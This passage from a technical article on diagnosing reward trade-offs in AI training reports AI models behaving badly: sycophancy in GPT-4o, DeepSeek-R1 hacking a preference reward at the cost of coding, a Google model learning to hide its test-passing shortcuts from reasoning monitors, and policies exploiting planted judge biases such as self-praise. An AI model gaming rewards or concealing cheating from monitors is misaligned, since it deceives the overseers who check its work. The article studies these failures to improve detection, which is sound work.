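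Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They weren't looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the model with favourable metrics, despite the testers' vague unease.

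The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had provided the decisive evidence of a problem, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It's unclear how far this was a trade between reward components. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. No published figure shows whether the primary signal's score fell, rose or stayed level, so we can't tell whether a separate curve for each reward would have revealed the problem.

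OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Checking whether each goal in that document had a matching evaluation would have revealed the gap. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

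### Preference reward and coding in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek found a similar conflict during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, describes a late stage of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards for math, code and logic with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek warns that too many steps with the preference-based rewards may lead to reward hacking, and a supplementary figure shows the preference reward rising while coding performance falls. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

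DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using its own model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times with the responses in random order. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and made sure that the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall. These steps reduce two well-known biases, towards the response in a particular position and towards longer responses, but they evidently left something that a policy could exploit.

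The trade also works differently from those in earlier sections, such as the math experiments, where correctness and brevity competed within one response's total. In DeepSeek's recipe, coding prompts get a rule-based reward and general prompts get a learned one. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so these two rewards never compete directly. The conflict has to come through the parameters that all prompts share. Measuring the spread of each component within a group, as the theory of effective weights suggests, would therefore miss it.

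As with over-refusal, an average over all prompts could easily hide the loss. DeepSeek's training data had about 17,000 competition programming problems among roughly 158,000 prompts, or 11%. If a developer sampled prompts in those proportions and logged one average reward, a fall of 10 percentage points in coding would lower the average by only about 0.011. A rise of 0.026 in the helpfulness score on the 66,000 general prompts would cancel that out. On the usual scale for reward models, a rise that size means a win rate of 50.6%. Splitting the scores by type of prompt would reveal the loss, provided the types include ones that the new reward isn't supposed to affect.

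DeepSeek also deliberately traded some performance for readability. To discourage its model from switching languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. Tests showed that training with this reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read.

That makes it an accepted trade-off, whereas DeepSeek responded to the coding loss by limiting the reward that caused trouble.

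Of the five cases here, this is the clearest example of monitoring that worked, because DeepSeek noticed the conflict before release and changed its training recipe. The main text covers the episode in a couple of sentences.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Models that reason before answering sometimes write in their reasoning that they are about to take a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. Developers can search this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

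According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related words in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training. But features of the solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the word frequency would have missed both increases and concluded that the penalty was working.

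These percentages measure different things, so the table puts them on one scale for comparison. It starts from 1,000 shortcuts and assumes that their number rose by the same 26% as the telltale features.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | about four times as many |

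On this estimate, the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%. The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words. It can't be the fall in openly discussed shortcuts, because the total would then have dropped by almost half. Perhaps the words became less common because the model described its shortcuts in blander language, or stopped discussing shortcuts that it didn't take.

The model's solutions showed that cheating had increased, but both ways of reading its reasoning would have misled a developer. Counting words suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half, and counting the shortcuts the model mentioned suggested a small improvement. The penalty could lower the word count by discouraging either shortcuts or talk about them, and changing the wording was apparently easier.

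This can happen without any reward component falling. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, where a quality went unmeasured, Google measured the right quality here, but training made the measure unreliable. A perfect reader of the reasoning would have caught 89% of the shortcuts at the start of this run and 64% at the end. Refusal counts and length also become unreliable once developers train on them. It is worse when written reasoning becomes unreliable, because people also use it to check for other misbehaviour.

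Google compared this with a similar run in which the scorer couldn't see the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of shortcuts in the comparison run, so the 26% rise might have happened even without the penalty.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google analysed it after the fact, so we can't tell from it how quickly a team would notice the same mistake in a large run. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

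### A crystal generator and its repaired rewards

Models other than language models also trade one reward for another. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that proposes new crystalline materials. The reward combined stability, novelty and diversity. A benchmark then measured the share of proposals that were new, distinct and at least nearly stable.

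Prakash and colleagues added each part of the final reward after the model had exploited an earlier version. When the stability reward had no upper limit, the model moved towards combinations of elements that have few known competitors and for which the energy-estimation software gives absurdly good values. In another exploit, it took a single element, such as magnesium, and packed its atoms in a new arrangement, which the benchmark counted as a new material.

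Counting the elements in each proposal could reveal the second exploit, but the benchmark score couldn't, because the exploit worked on the benchmark too. This table compares the original model, a run without the rule against single-element crystals, and a run with the complete reward.

| | Original model | No single-element rule | Complete reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 13.4% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
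| Score without single-element crystals | 13.2% | 17.5% | 45.4% |

Without the rule, the score nearly tripled, but removing the single-element crystals eliminates most of the gain. With the complete reward, almost all of the gain remains after removing them. The researchers also checked 67 structures with a slower, more exact method of calculating energies, and its results agreed with the software's on 63 of them.

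The reward ignores any proposal with too few known competitors to judge its stability, so the proposal is neither rewarded nor penalized. This repair could have created a new exploit, because single-element crystals always fall into this group, and Prakash and colleagues found that training drifts towards regions that carry no penalty. They therefore gave single-element crystals the lowest score instead of ignoring them.

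Even the complete reward has drawbacks that the benchmark score doesn't show. The share of proposals that pass basic structural checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. Of 2,500 proposals, 7 were new materials that met a stricter standard of stability, compared with 8 for the original model. The large gain was in nearly stable materials, which may be what the researchers wanted but would not help a chemist who needs fully stable ones.

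### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

We can't estimate how often reward trades happen from these five cases, because we don't know how many runs they came from. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release and describes a failure in one. But the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and could have missed smaller shifts in the other four, so we can't infer a failure rate of one in five.

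Published reports are also a biased sample. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs where a model trades one reward for another, developers see a component curve fall in 60, adjust a weight and don't report it. In 30, nobody notices the trade. In the other 10, someone discovers the loss late and writes about it. A reader of those 10 reports would conclude that developers usually catch trades too late, although in this example they caught most of them early. The reports would also leave out the 30 unnoticed trades and any false alarms, in which a component fell but the model was fine.

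But other incentives discourage reporting failures. Verma complains that published work on reinforcement learning mostly covers the small fraction of runs that succeeded. A company is also more likely to explain a failure its users have already seen than one it caught privately.

For similar reasons, the cases are weak evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Verma's comparison runs partly contradict the explanation they were meant to support. Google's comparison isolates the penalty's effect on what the model wrote, but not on how often it cheated. Prakash and colleagues could test particular exploits by removing parts of the reward, which is much easier with a crystal generator than with a product like ChatGPT.

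A falling reward component curve did not give the first warning in any of the five accounts. The evidence came from exact match on held-out questions, the impressions of testers and users, coding performance, features of the solutions, and the makeup of the proposed crystals. Component curves can still be useful, because developers can quickly fix a trade that shows up plainly in one, and few people write papers about such fixes.

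## Testing the diagnostics themselves

A component curve is useful only if, throughout training, its score measures the quality it is named for. Training can make a working measure unreliable, as happened with Google's penalty on written reasoning. Developers can look for such faults by testing each score on cases with known answers.

### Does a score match its name?

ArmoRM is a reward model with 19 separate scores, called heads. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* presents each head as a quality that people can understand, such as honesty, verbosity or safety, partly so that developers can prevent reward hacking. A small network weights the heads based on the prompt, and the final score is their weighted sum. If the names are accurate, ArmoRM gives developers 19 ready-made component curves.

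The heads' names come from the datasets used to train them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, in the model card *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, list five heads for code and two for helpfulness, one from HelpSteer and one from UltraFeedback. In their example, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the head with the largest weight is code complexity. Verbosity comes second, with a negative weight. The heads may have different scales, so the weights don't show how much each head contributed, but "code complexity" is clearly a poor description of what that head does here.

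A head that measures its attribute accurately can still fail the obvious test, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. A head that measured length perfectly, scoring longer responses higher, would agree with the benchmark only about 40% of the time, which is below chance, while a head labelled "readability" that only rewarded short answers would score above chance.

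A fairer test uses pairs of responses that differ mainly in one quality. HelpSteer rates each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using data the reward model did not train on, developers could select pairs that differ by at least two points on verbosity and by no more than one on each of the other four. The verbosity head should give the wordier response the higher score. Developers should run the other heads on the same pairs too, because if the helpfulness head separates them equally well, it may be partly measuring verbosity. They also need to check that each name is matched to the right head, because the example code stores the names only as a list, and a misplaced entry would produce plausible results for the wrong head.

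A reward model can still work if its individual heads fail this test. If 19 heads each picked the better response 60% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 81% of the time. Real heads make overlapping errors, so voting would help less, but ArmoRM can also learn to give unreliable heads little weight. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench with its heads combined, which is a reason to trust the combined score as a reward but doesn't justify plotting any single head as a component curve.

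### When component scores move together

AI judges can also fail to score criteria independently. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare responses to the 500 queries in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

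The criteria also explained the overall verdicts poorly, leaving from 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Some of that may be random noise, and some may arise because AI judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes. Converting the verdicts to Elo scores hid the poor fit, because the criteria then explained nearly all the variance.

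A halo effect can make a trade disappear from the component curves. Suppose each measured score is a mixture of the true quality and the judge's general impression, with a share h coming from the impression:

measured change = (1 − h) × true change + h × change in impression

Suppose correctness falls by 0.20 and style improves by 0.30. If the impression is the average of the two, it improves by 0.05.

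| Share from general impression (h) | Measured change in correctness | Measured change in style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | +0.300 |
| 0.5 | −0.075 | +0.175 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.100 |
| 0.9 | +0.025 | +0.075 |

At h = 0.8 the measured loss of correctness disappears, and above that it looks like a gain. If style makes up 80% of the impression instead of half, the measured loss disappears at h = 0.5. The accounting identity doesn't help, because it splits the measured total into measured parts that all contain the same impression.

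But high correlations alone don't prove that this is happening. The models that Feuer and colleagues compared probably differed in general ability. Stronger models tend to give answers that are more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge's scores for these qualities would be correlated.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this by constructing 210 short science answers with known correct scores and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each one against a ten-item list. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard measure of how strongly the items correlate was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The close match is partly luck, because the same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the measure to about 0.47. But in simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%,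 changing only how much the answers varied moved it from 0.01 to 0.68. Developers who have correct labels for some responses should therefore compute the same measure on those labels, and suspect a halo effect only if the judge's value is clearly higher.

Correlated criteria can still be worth measuring separately. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five rubric criteria had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, yet each contributed distinctly to the decision to accept or reject the work.

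### AI essay raters compared with people

In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real correlations between qualities. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies, three times each. A statistical model then predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency also tends to do so on the others, its residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) are correlated. Sunkavalli calls the average of these correlations residual halo.

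The AI judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had residual halos of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. The AI judges therefore seemed to show more halo than people on average, but the judges had scored different essays against a different rubric. Sunkavalli then had AI judges score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the human and AI scores together.

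| Essays | AI judges: range | AI judges: median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On the same essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater, so the result of the first comparison did not hold. Sunkavalli treats the question as open rather than settled in favour of AI, because the second comparison wasn't part of the registered plan and might not have happened if the first had shown no difference. The same human raters' residual halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 just because the analysis included the AI judges. Figures from separate analyses therefore aren't comparable, and developers who want to know whether halo grew between two checkpoints should analyse both together.

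The study also tested a simple remedy, which was to score each competency in a separate call. With six cheaper judges, this reduced the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. It requires one call per criterion instead of one per response.

### Editing one quality at a time

A judge that gives the same answer every time can still be measuring the wrong thing. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), two of 21 judges had a retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favored responses in a particular position. A better test is to edit a response in a known way and see whether the score changes.

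Chen and colleagues tested judges that were asked whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They measured invariance (S), the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't change the claim's strength or scope, such as reordering clauses. They also measured sensitivity (R), the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that makes the claim go further, such as removing "may". Both measures are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 but an R of 0.

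Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits where the majority agreed with the intended effect. The researchers then converted graded scores from seven judges into verdicts, using a cutoff that kept S at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges ignored most harmless edits (S = 0.945) but missed about two-thirds of the important ones (R = 0.319).

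| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
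| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges were worst at detecting removed hedges and added intensifiers. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues had similar trouble with assertive wording. If training taught a model to drop its hedges, these judges would detect the change in only about a fifth of cases, so a calibration curve based on their verdicts would greatly understate the loss. With several hundred responses, the curve might still fall enough for a developer to notice.

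R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction, so it may overstate how well the judges did. The researchers had to drop both types of edit that added length, because the annotators couldn't agree well enough on whether the extra words changed the claim. The high S therefore doesn't show that judges ignore padding.

Developers could make a similar test for any component. For correctness, they might insert one factual error into each of 100 responses, and make another 100 copies with only the wording changed. People should confirm that the edits had the intended effect. Repeating the test with responses from a late checkpoint would also be useful, because a judge that detects errors in the original model's plain answers may miss them in the longer answers the model writes after training.

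A second judge may miss the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers, on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a response and a criterion. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of the rubric, because the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. Even so, agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems. This also affects the exploitation rate, because a panel that makes the same error as the training judge will not reject the credit that judge wrongly gave.

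Human labels are the best way to avoid shared errors, and a small set can be enough to correct a judge's pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* uses such a set to estimate how often the judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails a response, then adjusts the threshold for declaring a model safe. The adjustment accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, which controls the rate of false alarms. Comparing two checkpoints still requires human labels for responses from both.

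### When the judge itself changes

A component's score can shift during a long run just because the company hosting the judge updates it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same essays, and the average score changed noticeably in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who made that switch halfway through a run would see the quality score fall steeply even if the policy hadn't changed.

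The simplest precaution is to use a fixed version of the judge. If that isn't possible, developers can regularly rescore a fixed set of responses. With 20 essays, this check would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

### When the policy makes a good checker look bad

A component's checker can also appear to get worse because the policy has improved. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies this effect when developers test the checker against overall success instead of success on that component.

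Suppose a response to a math problem succeeds only if it has the required format and a correct answer. A format checker scores each response. A developer can test the checker by computing its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Let q be the share of failures that have the right format but a wrong answer. The remaining failures, a share of 1 − q, have the wrong format. Let A_own be the AUC when the checker compares successes only with badly formatted responses, and A_cross the AUC when it compares them only with well-formatted wrong answers. A randomly chosen failure is badly formatted with probability 1 − q and well formatted with probability q, so

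AUC = (1 − q) A_own + q A_cross

Now take a perfect format checker, which gives 1 to every well-formatted response and 0 to every other. Successes always beat badly formatted responses, so A_own = 1. They always tie with well-formatted wrong answers, so A_cross = 1/2. Therefore

AUC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns the format, nearly all its remaining failures are wrong answers in the right format, and q approaches 1. At q = 0.96, a perfect checker has an AUC of just 0.52.

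Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, after training a model on its own better and worse answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Successful responses | 30% | 65% |
| q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of the learned format checker | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| AUC of a perfect format checker | 0.922 | 0.519 |
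| A_own of the learned checker | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The learned checker still spotted bad formatting almost perfectly, but its AUC fell to chance because the model had nearly stopped making format errors. After training, those errors contributed at most 0.04 to the AUC, so the overall AUC barely measured how well the checker spotted them.

This kind of test can favour a worse checker. In a second task, generating engine designs, the component was whether a design was feasible. A learned checker was slightly worse than a perfect one at spotting infeasible designs (A_own of 0.966 compared with 1), but it picked up a little information about the other requirement (A_cross of 0.519 compared with 0.5). At q = 0.97, the learned checker had the higher AUC, 0.532 compared with 0.515. A developer who selected checkers by this test would gradually replace a feasibility checker with a predictor of overall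 success.

Retraining the checker in response to a low AUC can make it worse. In a third task, models designed programs for analysing heart signals, and the checker judged whether each program stayed within limits on time, processing and memory. The checker was initially perfect on the component's own labels. Retraining it on new outputs labelled for overall success lowered its AUC on the component by 0.09 to 0.12 for a small neural network and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision trees. The retrained checkers also let through more programs that broke the limits when they were used as filters.

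Labels for the component itself mostly prevented the damage, but in one of four settings the AUC still fell by 0.235 because the fresh outputs contained too few violations for the checker to learn from. Adding outputs from the original model, which violated the limits more often, kept the AUC at 1.000 in every setting.

Developers can therefore fix this by keeping examples of the component's own failures and using them for both testing and retraining. Collecting these examples early takes the least labeling. To find 50 failed responses with bad formatting, a developer needs to label about 60 failed responses at q = 0.16, but about 1,250 at q = 0.96.

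The problem arises only when developers test a component against the overall outcome, on fresh outputs from the policy. Testing a format checker against format labels avoids it, provided the test includes enough format errors. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any current training system runs the whole cycle of testing and retraining, and they did not retrain a checker the size of a language model. A low AUC also doesn't prove that the checker is fine. In one control experiment, the AUC fell in the same way when an optimizer did exploit the checker, which rated the optimizer's designs as almost certainly feasible when only 1.8% were.

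### Planting a bias in the judge

Another way to test a diagnostic is to plant a fault and see whether the diagnostic finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment for this purpose. One judge scores each response against a rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward when it detects a planted feature, such as self-praise. Because the researchers record the two scores separately, they can see when the policy starts to exploit this bias.

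In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction following and on medical questions, using a judge with planted preferences for specific words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings to its instruction-following responses or to use the rewarded format in its medical ones, possibly because these features were too rare for it to discover in time. A run in which the policy exploits no bias is therefore weak evidence that the judge has none.

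The table shows when the exploitation began. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | First step of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
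| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, probably because training on the real task also makes such a feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. However, a 400-step trial would have missed both self-praise results, which is another reason to distrust short trial runs.

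Exploiting a planted bias lowered performance on the task compared with an unbiased run. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with a self-praise bonus. The models trained with the other two exploited biases scored 44.4 and 43.2. Those two models still beat the untrained one, so a developer would have needed the unbiased run to notice the loss.

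An outside benchmark could fail to reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the unbiased run scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences they deliberately introduced.

They then tested whether detectors could find when the exploitation began, using only the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. Their own detector is an AI agent that compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it began. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps. General coding agents also found the exploitation in all six runs, but were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed all three medical runs, even when one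 of them could see the scores. A single response with a blessing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when blessings become much more common.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors would do in practice. Every run in the comparison contained one bias that the policy had exploited, so it can't measure how often a detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Real judges also have several biases at once. The true starting point of the exploitation is uncertain too, because it depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. For the format run, different thresholds put it anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

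### Testing many components at once

Even valid scores will produce false alarms if developers test enough of them. Suppose none of a rubric's 20 criteria has changed between two checkpoints, and a developer tests each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one criterion appears to have changed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Repeating this at ten checkpoints, for 200 tests in total, would produce about ten false alarms, half of them apparent losses.

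The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 criteria, the threshold for each would be 0.25%. Rao and Callison-Burch used a slightly less strict version. Of the 27 accuracy comparisons between Jev and the other judges, eight were significant before the correction and four after it.

Sunkavalli used random shuffling instead, which allows for correlations between the tests. Sunkavalli tested whether adjusting for severity would change the ranking of the AI judges, and 16 pairs of judges swapped places. But the largest swap was only 0.029 on the agreement scale, and a swap would have to exceed 0.107 to be unusual under random adjustments, so all 16 could easily have been chance.

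Correction makes real losses harder to detect. In the earlier example of human ratings, detecting a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45% took 783 comparisons. At the 0.25% level it takes about 1,490. A developer looking for harm may not want to collect that many for every criterion. A reasonable compromise is to name the primary component before the run, test it at the full 5% level, and use new prompts to recheck apparent losses on the other criteria. Only about one false loss in 40 would be significant in the same direction again.

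### Choosing a checkpoint and keeping a sealed test set

Diagnostics also become less reliable when developers use them to choose which checkpoint to keep. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally helpful, with a true score of 0.60, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.63 on average. The developer will choose that checkpoint and report a gain of 0.03 that does not exist. Verma's inflated headline scores came from a similar procedure.

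The same problem can defeat a rule meant to prevent trades. Suppose the developer allows helpfulness to fall by no more than 0.02, but all ten checkpoints have really lost 0.03. With a standard error of 0.02, each checkpoint has a 31% chance of appearing to pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 97%. Using sixteen times as many prompts would cut the standard error to 0.005, but the chance of at least one appearing to pass would still be about 21%. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar errors on the same prompts, so the real chances of at least one appearing to pass would be somewhat lower.

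Developers can fix this by sealing a set of evaluation prompts before training and not using them for the reward, for tuning weights or for choosing checkpoints. They also write down in advance the judge's version, the primary component and the largest acceptable loss. After choosing a checkpoint, they score it, the starting model and the primary-only run on the sealed prompts. In the example with a standard error of 0.02, the chosen checkpoint would have only a 31% chance of passing again on these prompts, however many others the developer had tried.

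The sealed set can't correct for a judge that misses removed hedges or a policy that has learned to exploit it, because the same errors will recur on new prompts. Some of the sealed prompts therefore need human labels or answers that a program can check. Developers should also use the set as rarely as possible. If they reject a checkpoint because of its sealed score and then test another, they are selecting on the sealed set too, and will need fresh prompts for a fair final test.
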